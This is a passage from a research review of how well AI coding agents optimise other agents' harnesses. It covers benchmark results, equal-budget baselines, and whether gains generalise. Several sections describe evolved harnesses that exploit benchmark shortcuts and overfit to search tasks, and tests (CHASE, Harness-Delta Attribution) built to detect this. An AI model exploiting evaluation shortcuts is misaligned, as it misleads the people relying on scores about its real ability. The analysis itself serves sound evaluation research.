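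Progress is easier to measure when the benchmark stays the same and only the optimiser model changes. Ursekar and colleagues did this on OfficeQA with five successive GPT releases in Codex and five Claude Opus releases in Claude Code. Normalised gain rose with every GPT release, from 0.03 to 0.49, and three of the four steps were larger than the task's resolution band. Gain for the Opus releases ranged from 0.37 to 0.59 and did not rise every time, although the newest release beat the oldest by more than the band.

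The rise in the GPT series is too large to be noise. The ups and downs in the Opus series may well be noise, because two runs of the same configuration on OfficeQA can differ by more than 0.2. The Opus series may also have been close to a limit, since its best gain is about what swapping in mini-swe-agent would achieve. If that gain is about the most the target model can reach, OfficeQA scores will not show further progress by the strongest optimisers.

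Newer models scored higher in two other benchmarks. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, Lu and colleagues report that the average score rose from 0.443 with Opus 4.6 to 0.609 with Opus 4.7 in software engineering, and from 0.262 to 0.393 in command-line work. In Singularity-Bench, Opus 5 scored 0.80 and Opus 5.5 scored 1.25, both in Claude Code. Zhou and colleagues appear to have run each agent once per task, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but Opus 5.5 did better on all six tasks.

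Most of the models in these studies now have newer successors. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol succeed the Opus and GPT Sol models that led HarnessOpt-Bench and Evo-Bench, and the Claude and GPT models in VeRO, the Meta-Agent Challenge and AgentHPOBench are even older. Findings about these models' weaknesses, such as the failure to match a minimal agent, may not hold for current models.

### The optimiser model and its coding tool

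HarnessOpt-Bench has the best evidence on how much the optimiser model and its coding tool each contribute, because Ursekar and colleagues ran every model in both opencode and the model developer's own tool. The table gives the normalised gain in opencode first, then in the developer's tool.

| Optimiser model | OfficeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | Terminal-Bench | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5** | 0.63 / 0.59 | 0.48 / 0.41 | 0.29 / 0.18 | 0.47 / 0.42 |
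| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 0.51 / 0.53 | 0.15 / 0.07 | 0.15 / 0.10 | 0.25 / 0.33 |
| **Kimi K3** | 0.41 / 0.59 | 0.16 / 0.23 | 0.12 / 0.16 | 0.28 / 0.31 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 0.29 / 0.49 | 0.09 / 0.03 | 0.13 / 0.12 | 0.31 / 0.49 |
| **GPT-5.6 Terra** | 0.14 / 0.07 | 0.02 / −0.03 | 0.04 / 0.01 | 0.17 / 0.30 |

The gain changed by 0.142 on average when only the model changed, and by 0.079 when only the tool changed. The developer's own tool did better than opencode in 9 of the 20 pairings and worse in the other 11, so a developer's tool gives its model no general advantage.

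Both averages include noise. The differences between published pairs of runs suggest that two identical configurations with two runs each would differ by about 0.06 on average. Much of the 0.079 could therefore be noise, but the 0.142 is well above what noise would produce. The ratio between them also depends on which models and tools Ursekar and colleagues compared. Their five models range from Opus 5 to the much weaker Terra, while the tools are all mature products. Five closely matched models would probably have produced a smaller model effect.

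The even split between tools includes two models with opposite patterns. Opus 5 scored higher in opencode on all four tasks, and Kimi K3 scored higher in its own tool on all four. With only four tasks per model, either pattern could easily be chance. The clearest exception is GAIA, where Ursekar and colleagues also tried two more public tools, goose and mini-swe-agent. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 0.18 more in Codex than in the best of the three public tools, and Terra gained 0.13 more. These differences are four to five times the resolution band. A benchmark that used only one shared tool would have understated what the two GPT models can do on this task.

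Larger differences appear in Singularity-Bench, where Zhou and colleagues ran four open-weight models in both Claude Code and Codex. GLM 5.3 scored 0.66 in Claude Code and 0.37 in Codex, and MiniMax M3 scored 0.61 and 0.22. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored higher in Codex, at 0.70 against 0.49, and Kimi K3 scored about the same in both. Complete failures explain part of these gaps. GLM 5.3 produced no working harness in Codex, and that zero accounts for almost half of the gap between its scores. One run per task is too few to tell whether the tool caused the failure or the run was unlucky.

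The result from AgentHPOBench is more modest. Huai and colleagues compared their own simple interface with the developers' tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.407 in the simple interface and 0.332 in Claude Code, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.305 in the simple interface and 0.266 in Codex. In VeRO, Ursekar and colleagues found that configurations using Sonnet 4.5 averaged between 0.53 and 0.61. Three models tested in one configuration averaged between 0.52 and 0.59, so the tool and its settings mattered about as much as the model there. However, the VeRO configurations differ in more than the tool, since some restrict what the optimiser may edit.

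The model probably affects the result more than the tool does when the models differ a lot in ability and all the tools work properly. But the choice of tool can still decide the result for a particular model on a particular task, so a ranking that runs each model in a different tool ranks combinations of model and tool rather than models alone.

### What the better optimisers do differently

The run records make it possible to compare how successful and unsuccessful optimisers work. For HarnessOpt-Bench, Ursekar and colleagues measured what share of their eight listed harness parts each configuration had changed at some point in its search. Configurations that tried more of them tended to gain more on every task, with rank correlations between 0.34 and 0.88. (A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.)

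The correlation between the number of parts an optimiser changes and its gain doesn't support advising optimisers to explore more widely. On OfficeQA, Opus 5 changed all eight parts in both tools, and Terra changed between 44% and 69% of them. A more capable model may have more ideas and better ones, in which case the number of parts it changes is a sign of its ability and not the reason for its gain.

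If exploring more widely caused larger gains, a given model should usually do better in the tool where it changed a larger share of the parts. The published figures allow a rough test of this. The share differed between opencode and the developer's tool for 16 pairings of a model and a task, and the configuration with the larger share had the higher gain in only 6 of them. The differences in share are often small, so this does not rule out a benefit, but it suggests that the correlation comes mostly from differences between models.

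The analysis also presumably missed edits that Opus 5 made through mini-swe-agent. On GAIA, the recorded share is zero for all five models when they used that tool, yet Opus 5 gained 0.36 with it. The GAIA seed doesn't work at all, so Opus 5 must have changed something. Ursekar and colleagues add that the share is correlated with the total amount of editing, so they cannot separate breadth from effort in their data.

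Optimisers that spent a larger share of their actions reading evaluation output tended to gain less, with correlations between −0.31 and −0.64. Only 7 of the 111 runs requested any detailed traces, making 16 requests in total. Ursekar and colleagues suggest that a list of failed cases may be enough to locate a problem on these tasks, so reading a whole trace isn't worth the space it takes up in the model's context. Frequent reading may also be a result of poor gains rather than their cause, since an optimiser whose edits keep failing has more reason to go back to the results. The experiment in which Lee and colleagues deliberately varied access to traces, and found a large benefit, is better evidence about what traces can do for an optimiser that uses them.

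For the Meta-Agent Challenge, Lu and colleagues compared six features of each run with its final score, after subtracting the domain average. The two best predictors were total running time and the average time between evaluations. They conclude that successful optimisers think for longer between evaluations and use the scorer sparingly.

Their two best predictors, running time and the average gap between evaluations, overlap because the gap is roughly the running time divided by the number of evaluations. They found that longer runs score higher and that the number of evaluations hardly matters, so longer gaps will automatically go with higher scores. Subtracting the domain average also doesn't remove the differences between models. Lu and colleagues found that weak optimisers often settled early on a minimal agent and stopped, which would produce a short run and a low score. Opus 4.7 was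 both faster and better than the older Opus 4.6, finishing command-line work 46% sooner and in 23% fewer turns.

The finished agents are more informative than the scores about what works. In mathematics, science and programming, the best agents were simple. They called the target model several times in parallel, varied the prompt so the answers would not all share the same mistake, and took a majority vote. They also let the model run code and adjusted their effort to the time left. None of the best agents used the elaborate planning or search structures common in the research literature. For software engineering and command-line work, the best agents were short loops with a few tools and one reminder to check every requirement before finishing. Other optimisers committed early to a poor design and spent the rest of their time fixing small errors in it.

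A similar narrowing appears in VeRO. Ursekar and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the changes their own coding agent made between one evaluation and the next. After the first round, the variety of changes dropped sharply, and the agent changed the prompt more than half the time in every configuration. They interpret this as the agent falling back on safe edits after more ambitious ones failed. This behaviour would also produce a link between breadth and gain, since an optimiser whose first ideas work has less reason to narrow its changes.

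Zhou and colleagues read the full records of Opus 5.5's runs and report that it measured the hardware before choosing a design, had a complete system running early, planned around the deadline and decided in advance how it would choose the final version. These are sensible engineering habits, but they come from one successful agent, and the team did not test how much each one contributed to its success.

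To find out whether a habit causes better results, researchers have to change it while keeping the optimiser the same. Zhou and colleagues did this on the inference task by requiring the agent to give at least five pieces of work to subagents, which are extra copies of the model that the agent directs. Opus 5.5's simulated income rose from $7.31 to $10.32 per GPU-hour, while GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from $9.70 to $2.09. Opus 5.5 gave a GPU to each subagent that built or tested components, so they could try out their work. GPT-6.1 Sol kept the GPUs for itself and had its subagents make small patches to the slow software it started with, which it had replaced entirely when working alone.

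With one run per condition, even these differences could be partly luck. The team's tests of reasoning effort, which sets how much a model thinks before it acts, show how much results can vary. Opus 5.5 beat SGLang at the medium setting and the two highest settings, but not at the settings named "low" and "high". The four runs below the maximum setting all ended early, after 3.8 to 10.9 of the 12 hours, and those that lasted longer scored higher.

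## Better harness or more attempts

The benchmarks measure an optimiser's gain by comparing the edited harness with the seed. But the optimiser may have run the target agent hundreds of times to find that harness, and the seed gets no extra attempts in return. In July 2026, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington argued that such comparisons are unfair. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, reason roughly as follows:

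1. A search for a better harness attempts the tasks many times and learns from the results.
2. An agent that spends the same attempts directly on the tasks, with its harness unchanged, also scores higher.
3. A gain from the search is therefore evidence of a better harness only if it exceeds the gain from the extra attempts.

The comparison in step 3 is an *equal-budget baseline*. Wang and colleagues also object that developers often search on the same public tasks they use for their final score, which makes overfitting more likely.

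Step 1 is hard to dispute. Step 2 already had some support. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) gave each method $20 per problem to write programs for nine mathematical problems. A simple method, which shows the model a random selection of its earlier working programs and asks for more, matched or beat the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve on six of them. On competition mathematics, a hand-written majority vote over several answers beat the agents that every automated search found. Step 3 is contentious because it depends on what people want the harness for.

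### Four ways to spend five attempts

Wang and colleagues tested the argument on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with a starting harness that has one tool for running shell commands. They compared four methods, each with five attempts per task:

- **Parallel sampling** runs the starting harness five times on a task and submits one of the attempts.
- **Sequential refinement** also keeps the harness, but each new attempt builds on feedback about the last one.
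- **Harness evolution** runs one harness on all the tasks, has a coding agent revise it, and repeats. It produces a single harness for every task.
- **Harness scaling** revises the harness between attempts at the same task, so the revisions can be specific to that task.

In the first experiment, the methods had no test results, so they relied on the model's own judgement of its attempts. Averaged over the models in the study, parallel sampling scored 72.3 and harness evolution 67.4, against 68.2 for a single attempt with the starting harness. In the second experiment, the methods received pass-or-fail test results for each attempt, and parallel sampling scored 82.0 and harness evolution 69.7.

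The results for Claude Opus 4.6, the model with which harness evolution did best, help to explain the second gap:

| Method | No test results | With test results: single-attempt score | With test results: solved in any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting harness, one attempt** | 69.9 | 69.9 | – |
| **Parallel sampling** | 74.7 | 84.8 | 84.8 |
| **Sequential refinement** | 73.0 | 83.1 | 90.4 |
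| **Harness evolution** | 71.4 | 73.0 | 83.2 |
| **Harness scaling** | 76.0 | 83.1 | 89.9 |

Parallel sampling uses the tests to select a successful attempt whenever there is one, so its two scores are the same and its "single-attempt" score is really the best of five. Scoring harness evolution on the best of its five attempts too shrinks the gap from 11.8 points to 1.6, or less than two tasks. So evolution solved almost as many tasks across its five attempts as plain repetition did, but its revised harness did not solve them reliably.

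In the third experiment, Wang and colleagues evolved a harness on 45 tasks, chose the best version on 10 others and tested it on the remaining 34. This experiment leaves out parallel sampling and the two task-specific methods because they produce nothing reusable. With Opus 4.6, the evolved harness scored 64.5 and the starting harness 63.3. With GPT-5.4, both scored 72.1. The average gain across the two models was only 0.6 points.

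With 34 test tasks, this experiment could easily miss a small gain. If two harnesses each get one attempt per task and their results differ on six tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Averaging over attempts and models reduces this error, but a real gain of a few points would still fit the data.

Wang and colleagues read the edits and found most of them sensible but narrow. Under harness scaling, for example, the coding agent recorded which version of a program to install for one task. Such notes save time on tasks the agent could already solve, but a core of hard tasks stayed unsolved. They suggest that Terminal-Bench scores may not depend much on the harness, since a shell and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks that the models can solve.

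### When repetition can replace a harness

Some improvements to a harness make the agent succeed more often on tasks it could already solve, and others let it solve new ones. Repeated attempts can replace only the first kind. If an agent solves a task with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Suppose a new harness raises $p$ from 0.3 to 0.6. The success rate doubles with one attempt, but rises only from 83% to 99% with five. If the old harness has no chance of solving the task, though, more attempts with it will not help.

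Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, measured both effects by running original and optimised harnesses up to 128 times per task. On LawBench, where the model predicts criminal charges, the optimised harness scored 25 points higher with one attempt but only 3 points higher with 64. Within 64 attempts, the original harness solved 53 of the 100 tasks. The optimised one solved 49 of those and 7 others.

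A HotpotQA question shows the opposite case. Answering it means finding the producer of the film *Blow Out*, which takes two searches. The original harness repeated the question as its second search and never found the right page in 128 attempts. The optimised harness searched for the name found in the first search, reached the page 125 times and answered correctly 122 times.

Counting a task as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeds assumes that somebody can recognise the correct attempt. Someone who needs one answer and cannot check it would benefit from most of the 25-point gain on LawBench.

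### Games, where revising the harness helped

Wang and colleagues expected harness changes to matter more on tasks that are unfamiliar, hard and rich in feedback, so they also tested two sets of games. Harness scaling, which revises the harness for one game at a time, beat sequential refinement with an equal budget by 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and by 11% on EdgeBench. These results support adapting a harness during a task, but they are not evidence that a single evolved harness carries over to new tasks.

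ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games without instructions, and Wang and colleagues used the 25 public ones. When the agent could write its own tools, Claude Opus 4.8 completed an average of 6.2 out of 7.3 levels per game, against 4.5 with a fixed harness. GPT-5.6 Terra completed 4.8 against 3.5. Both increases were just under 40%. The score rose by more because it depends on the square of the ratio of human actions to agent actions.

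In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra kept misreading small symbols on the screen. With a harness that could change only its written notes, it cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could also write tools, it wrote one that compared the symbols pixel by pixel and finished the game in 256 actions.

ARC-AGI-3 gives each method up to 2,000 game actions but does not count reasoning or tool use, so an agent can save actions by writing a program to search for the solution. EdgeBench makes a stricter comparison by giving each method 12 hours, including time spent revising the harness. Harness scaling scored higher there in 7 of 10 game-model pairings, but three pairings account for more than three quarters of the net gain. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time, so the 11% is suggestive at best.

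In *BOXBOX*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in software engineering. They gave agents four hours to make real software projects run faster without breaking them. They adapted both harness methods from Wang and colleagues' study, trained harness evolution on 40 projects, and tested every method on 50 others. The software ran 1.44 times as fast as before with the fixed starting harness, 1.54 times with harness scaling, and only 1.28 times with harness evolution. It ran 1.70 times as fast with the team's own system, in which the agent decides when to revise its harness during a task.

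### Can anyone pick the best attempt?

Defenders of harness search can reply that a deployed agent usually has no hidden test to show which of five attempts worked, for example when a company asks it to configure a server. This is a good reply to the comparison of 82.0 with 69.7, because parallel sampling needs the tests whenever the agent is used, whereas an evolved harness needs them only during development.

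It does not address the experiment without test results, in which parallel sampling still came out ahead. The lead was small, at 3.3 points for Opus 4.6, or about three tasks, and it fell to 1.7 points when Wang and colleagues doubled the number of attempts. The data do not establish that repetition is better, but the objection holds as long as harness evolution is not reliably better than repetition.

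Repeated attempts are a realistic option when users can check the answers, for example when a programmer has a test suite. A majority vote works without a test when answers are short enough to compare. Optimisers have discovered voting themselves, since the best agents in three domains of the Meta-Agent Challenge called the target model several times and took a vote. A better harness is therefore hard to separate from more attempts, because a harness can include repeated attempts.

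### Paying for a harness once

A stronger reply is that a developer only has to optimise a harness once and can then use it on any number of tasks. In the held-out experiment, five passes over 45 training tasks took 225 attempts. Making five attempts at every later task takes four more attempts per task than making one with the harness. The harness therefore requires fewer attempts in total after about 56 later tasks, if the quality is equal.

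The break-even point changes if the new harness costs more or less to run. If one attempt with it costs $r$ times as much as with the old one, the two approaches cost the same after $n$ tasks, where

$$225 + rn = 5n, \quad \text{so} \quad n = \frac{225}{5 - r}$$

A harness that doubles the cost of an attempt breaks even after 75 tasks, and one that costs five times as much never does. However, *StarHarness* (2026) reports that its evolved harness cost 17 to 53% less per task than another harness with prompts tuned by GEPA, on three sets of business tasks. The count of 225 attempts leaves out those on the 10 validation tasks. Testing five versions on all of them would add 50 attempts and raise the break-even point to about 69 tasks for a harness that leaves the cost of an attempt unchanged.

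Wang and colleagues do not count the cost of editing the harness, which they describe as very low compared with that of an attempt. This may not be true of every system. In Tan and colleagues' system, reviews of the harness accounted for 2.1% of the time in the median run but 13.8% of the model costs.

The amortisation argument is weakest in its assumption of equal quality. Over 1,000 further tasks, parallel sampling without test results would solve about 41 more than a single attempt if it kept its 4.1-point advantage. That would take 4,000 extra attempts, or about 98 per additional success. A harness with a true gain of only one point would solve 10 more tasks for 225 attempts, or about 23 per additional success, while a harness with no gain would waste all 225.

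For anyone with many tasks ahead, then, it matters more whether the evolved harness beats the starting one on new tasks than whether it beats five attempts on the old ones. Wang and colleagues found an average gain of only 0.6 points on new tasks, although other studies have found larger gains. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the evolved harness cost $24.56 per test run, against $23.22 for the starting harness. Spreading the training cost over the 150 test runs raised the evolved harness's cost to at least $33.73 per run. More test runs would reduce the training cost per run, but this harness would never pay for itself, because it cost more to run and was less effective than the starting one.

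### One method and five rounds

Wang and colleagues used one evolution method, Agentic Harness Engineering, and switched off its component that looks for published harnesses. This was reasonable because copying a harness already fitted to the benchmark is not learning from feedback. But their result may not hold for harness search in general.

Other methods have had trouble with similar tests. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) compares an evolved harness with the standard one at equal budget on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and reports success rates of 0.657 and 0.642. The two harnesses disagreed on only four tasks, so this is a tie. *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026) tested two further methods, Self-Harness and Meta-Harness, on held-out tasks. Across both methods, scores fell below those of the starting harness in 12 of 24 pairings of a harness and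 a benchmark. The paper's own method had the best or joint-best score in 8 of 12 pairings while using the smallest search budget, so the choice of method matters.

Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on Opus 4.6 with ten rounds instead of five. Without test results, harness evolution went from 71.4 to 71.9. Its gain on held-out tasks went from +1.2 to −0.3. This is fair evidence that five more rounds would not have changed the conclusion on this benchmark. It is weaker evidence about long searches in general, because Huang and colleagues' Evo-Bench allows up to 20 rounds and uses cases chosen for being sensitive to the harness.

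### What HarnessOpt-Bench still needs

HarnessOpt-Bench deals fairly well with the objection about overfitting to the search tasks. The test cases stay hidden, so an optimiser cannot raise its score by memorising fixes for them. It also can't gain from one lucky attempt, because Ursekar and colleagues average the nominated candidate's three attempts at each case instead of keeping the best.

However, the benchmark has no equal-budget baseline. Its seed and off-the-shelf harnesses show how much room there is for improvement, but not what the seed would score with more attempts. On OfficeQA, the optimiser's allowance of 588 development and validation attempts would be enough for almost six attempts at each of the 99 test questions. Ursekar and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark needs matched compute conditions.

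A second kind of baseline gives the starting harness the same computation per task as the finished one. This is the fairer comparison for a harness that people will reuse, since it ignores the one-time cost of the search. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, use it to split a gain into three parts:

$$S(\hat{H}) - S(H_0) = \underbrace{S(H_0^{\text{scale}}) - S(H_0)}_{\text{extra computation}} + \underbrace{S(\hat{H}) - S(\hat{H}^{\text{neutral}})}_{\text{overfitting}} + \underbrace{S(\hat{H}^{\text{neutral}}) - S(H_0^{\text{scale}})}_{\text{remainder}}$$

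$H_0$ is the starting harness and $\hat{H}$ is the evolved one. $H_0^{\text{scale}}$ is the starting harness given as much computation per task as $\hat{H}$ uses, for example through repeated attempts and a vote. $\hat{H}^{\text{neutral}}$ is the evolved harness after an AI agent, with a human reviewer, has removed any shortcuts that exploit the benchmark.

In one experiment on mathematics problems, an evolved harness gained 20 points. Overfitting accounted for about 11 of them and extra computation for 6, leaving 3 points as possible real improvement. Across the 21 settings with a significant gain, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computation for 14%. On CREATE, a test that rewards producing many good ideas, extra computation accounted for between 49% and 100% of each significant gain.

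These figures describe gains on the tasks used for the search, so the 54% is not an estimate for HarnessOpt-Bench, where hidden test cases should remove much of the overfitting. The share due to extra computation is more relevant there, because a candidate that calls the target model five times per question can still score higher on hidden cases. Ursekar and colleagues record the tokens each submitted harness uses per test case, so they have the data needed to give the seed the same amount of computation.

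Giving the OfficeQA seed six attempts at every test question would take 594 attempts, only about twice what it takes to score one candidate, and the same baseline could be used for every optimiser. OfficeQA's short answers could be combined by majority vote. Combining attempts is harder on Terminal-Bench, where each attempt ends in a changed computer system, so a model would have to judge which of the six to submit.

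## Whether the gains generalise

A harness that beats repeated attempts on current tasks may be no better than the seed on future ones. Papers on harness optimisation often report that a gain "generalises", but this can mean five different claims, each of which needs its own test.

| The gain carries over to | What changes | Test |
|---|---|---|
| **New cases** | The questions, which still come from the same benchmark | Score the finished harness on cases the optimiser never saw |
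| **A changed protocol** | The way the benchmark presents the same questions, such as the format of search results | Compare the gain over the seed before and after the change |
| **Other benchmarks or later tasks** | The kind of work, or the time at which it arrives | Run the finished harness, unedited, on the other tasks |
| **Another target model** | The language model inside the target agent | Run the finished harness, unedited, with the new model, and compare it with the seed under that model |
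| **Other optimisation problems** | The whole assignment | Run the optimiser again on other seeds and tasks |

Four of these claims are about a harness that an optimiser has already produced. Only the claim about other optimisation problems is about the optimiser itself, and a general ranking of optimisers depends on it.

### New cases

In *HarnessCompass*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used an optimiser to improve a harness on 50 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified, then scored the result on the other 450. The starting harness had a short prompt and one tool for running shell commands. GPT-5.4 was both the target model and the optimiser model.

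The optimiser has three parts, added one at a time. The first, a "generalisation gate", rejects any edit that mentions a particular task, test or piece of the code under repair, and requires every written lesson to state when it applies. The second has the target model report where the harness hindered it on tasks it failed, and uses a report only if the record of the attempt supports it. The third edits the executable parts in one copy of the harness and the written instructions in another, then merges the useful changes.

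| Harness | 50 tasks used in the search | 450 new tasks | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seed** | 54.0% | 51.6% | 0 |
| **AHE** | 63.0% | 54.7% | 20 |
| **HarnessCompass, gate only** | 62.0% | 58.4% | 2 |
| **Gate and agent reports** | 66.0% | 55.8% | 12 |
| **Gate, reports and merging** | 66.0% | 60.4% | 5 |

Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), which gained almost nothing on new Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks, kept about a third of its gain on the new tasks here (3.1 of 9.0 points), while the full version of HarnessCompass kept 8.8 of 12.0. With 450 tasks, the difference between two harnesses has a standard error of at most about 3.3 points, so the 8.8-point gain is very unlikely to be luck.

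The two versions of HarnessCompass that scored 66.0% in the search differed by 4.6 points on the new tasks, so a developer could not have used the search score to choose between them. The agent reports raised the search score by two tasks but lowered the score on new tasks by 2.6 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reports led to overfitting, which is plausible, but the 2.6-point drop is within the noise.

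The new tasks are not very new, though, because SWE-bench Verified covers only twelve Python projects, and 231 of its 500 tasks come from django. A random sample of 50 would contain about 23 django tasks, so the optimiser had probably seen tasks from most of the projects in the final test. The gate is meant to check whether an edit would help with an unfamiliar library, but this split hardly tests that. Dividing the tasks by project, as the Meta-Agent Challenge mostly does, would test it better.

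In *HarnessFlow*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a separate search on each of six benchmarks, including bug fixing, customer service and a simulated online shop. Their optimiser keeps every earlier harness in a tree and refines one of the five best, somewhat favouring those it has refined least. It gets 15 attempts per benchmark. The winning harnesses averaged 74.2% on the validation cases and 69.5% on new cases, compared with 58.6% for the seeds. Some of the drop of almost 5 points is probably selection bias, and some may come from harder test cases. The harnesses still beat the seeds on new cases in all six benchmarks, by 4.2 to 21.7 points. Hong and colleagues ran each finished harness five times, which measures how much its score varies, but a second search could have produced a different harness.

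### A changed protocol

Cases from one benchmark usually share the same file layout, document style and tool output, so a harness that depends on these features will do well on hidden cases too. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a benchmark-wide shortcut. Its main example is OfficeQA, whose questions are about 697 US Treasury documents. In those documents, 95.2% of the notes that give a unit, such as "in thousands of dollars", come directly before a table. An instruction to look for the unit just above the table would help on hidden questions as much as on visible ones, but would fail in an archive that prints units below its tables. An instruction to keep track of the unit of every figure would help with both the benchmark and the archive.

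A shortcut like this shows up when researchers change the presentation and leave the questions, answers and scoring alone. If $S_b$ is the score under the changed protocol $b$, the gain of harness $H$ over the seed $H_0$ and the part of the gain that the change destroys are

$$G_b(H) = S_b(H) - S_b(H_0), \qquad \Delta_b(H) = G_{\text{released}}(H) - G_b(H)$$

where $G_{\text{released}}$ is the gain on the benchmark as published. The seed's score has to come out of both gains because a new format may make the questions harder for every harness.

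Zhu and colleagues built this test into an optimiser called CHASE. One agent edits the harness, and a second agent, the Challenger, looks for a protocol change that destroys as much of the gain as possible. Automatic checks verify that the change leaves the tasks intact, and fresh tasks confirm the loss. From then on, CHASE accepts only harnesses that lose at most 5 points of their gain under that change. In the first round on OfficeQA, the new harness was 8.2 points ahead of the seed on the 49 questions used in the optimisation. After the Challenger changed the format of the search results, the harness was 5.1 points behind the seed.

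The clearest evidence that hidden cases can miss a shortcut comes from Syn-Ledger, a set of artificial accounting tasks in which the team planted shortcuts that they could later remove. They compared CHASE with HarnessEvolve, an optimiser that screens its edits on held-out tasks, and scored both on 208 new tasks:

| Harness | With the planted shortcuts | Shortcuts removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Seed** | 81.9% | 15.2% |
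| **HarnessEvolve** | 93.6% | 18.3% |
| **CHASE** | 87.2% | 38.3% |

HarnessEvolve gained 11.7 points on new tasks, but only 3.0 once the shortcuts were removed, and the 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain includes zero. An ordinary hidden test would have ranked it above CHASE. But the planted shortcuts are so strong that even the unedited seed loses 67 points without them, and Syn-Ledger results therefore can't be used to estimate how much shortcuts matter in real benchmarks.

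The evidence from real benchmarks is much weaker. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, a set of software-engineering tasks, Zhu and colleagues ran each harness five times on 21 new tasks, for 105 attempts. The seed solved 59, HarnessEvolve 68 and CHASE 71. With the bug reports reformatted and the fields in the tool output reordered, they solved 60, 64 and 71. HarnessEvolve's gain over the seed fell from 8.6 percentage points to 3.8, but that is a difference of only five attempts, which could easily be noise. The comparison also favours CHASE, because its own Challenger had found this change and CHASE could keep only a harness that withstood it. A change that neither optimiser had met before would be a fairer test.

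Zhu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much of a gain can depend on shortcuts. In the simplest case, where one of the $m$ protocols tested is already free of shortcuts, that part is at most the largest loss measured on $n$ test cases plus a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{8 \ln(4m/\alpha)}{n}}$$

and this holds with probability at least $1 - \alpha/2$. For OfficeQA, with two protocols, 76 test questions and $\alpha = 0.05$, the margin is 73 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 16,000 questions. As with the reusable holdout, the procedure is more useful than the guarantee.

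A company that wants an agent for its own archive can reasonably let the harness depend on that archive's table format. This dependence becomes a fault when somebody treats the score as evidence of skill with financial documents in general.

### Later tasks

Developers rarely optimise an agent only once, because new kinds of failure keep appearing after release. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) simulated this in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, using 22 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. Three optimisers, GEPA, Meta-Harness and RELAI-VCL, each had 200 attempts to improve an agent on 12 of the tasks. The team then tested the agent on the other 10 without further changes, and gave the optimiser another 200 attempts on all 22. All three authors work at RELAI.ai, which makes RELAI-VCL.

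They tested every agent twice on each task and report the 10 later tasks mainly as part of an average over all 22. Separating them gives these numbers of successful attempts:

| Agent | 12 original tasks, after the first round | 10 later tasks, before any work on them | All 22 tasks, after the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting agent** | 15 of 24 | 10 of 20 | 25 of 44 (not optimised) |
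| **GEPA** | 17 of 24 | 7 of 20 | 32 of 44 |
| **Meta-Harness** | 16 of 24 | 14 of 20 | 26 of 44 |
| **RELAI-VCL** | 19 of 24 | 13 of 20 | 34 of 44 |

Meta-Harness did slightly better than RELAI-VCL on the later tasks alone, although Wang and colleagues describe RELAI-VCL in one summary as the only optimiser with positive transfer to unseen tasks. RELAI-VCL has the best score over all 22 tasks because it did better on the 12 it had already worked on. The right-hand column of the table doesn't measure transfer, because every optimiser had practised on all the tasks by then.

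The samples are also tiny. The difference between two agents on 20 attempts has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so GEPA's three fewer successes and Meta-Harness's four extra ones could both be due to chance. But GEPA's edits support the team's view that it overfitted. Its prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first round and 195 in the second, mostly through lessons about particular tasks. Meta-Harness had made general repairs, such as better handling of malformed tool calls, which could plausibly help with any command-line task. But in the second round, all its new candidates did worse than the agent it already had.

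RELAI-VCL rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already solve. Wang and colleagues suggest that this rule also filters out narrow fixes, which would explain the good transfer. Their comparison with GEPA can't confirm this because GEPA could change only the prompt, while RELAI-VCL could also change tools, memory and code. Running RELAI-VCL with the rule switched off would isolate the rule's effect.

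### Other benchmarks

A change to a harness can improve its performance on one benchmark and worsen it on another. In the VeRO study, a new verification tool helped the simple Pawn agent on GAIA but hurt it on SimpleQA. Testing on a hidden GAIA split would not have revealed the loss.

Even a change of documents can reverse a ranking. Zhu and colleagues took the harnesses optimised on OfficeQA and ran them on OfficeQA Pro V2, which has 90 questions about different financial documents. HarnessEvolve had the best score on OfficeQA's hidden questions, 69.3% against 68.0% for the seed, but the worst on the new documents, 24.1% against 27.0% for the seed. CHASE scored 30.4% on the new documents, and its lead over HarnessEvolve is larger than chance would usually produce.

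One way to get a more general harness is to optimise it on several kinds of work at once. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) had one model both solve the tasks and rewrite the harness it was running on. The process started from a 49-line harness and ran for five rounds, each using 60 fresh tasks from five benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, OfficeQA Pro and a bank's help desk. On new tasks from the same benchmarks, the final harness scored 5.3 points higher than the seed with GLM-5.3 and 5.0 points higher with GPT-5.6 Sol, which brought it to about the level that Claude Code and Codex reached with those models. Xu repeated the GPT-5.6 Sol run three times, and the three final averages were within a point of each other.

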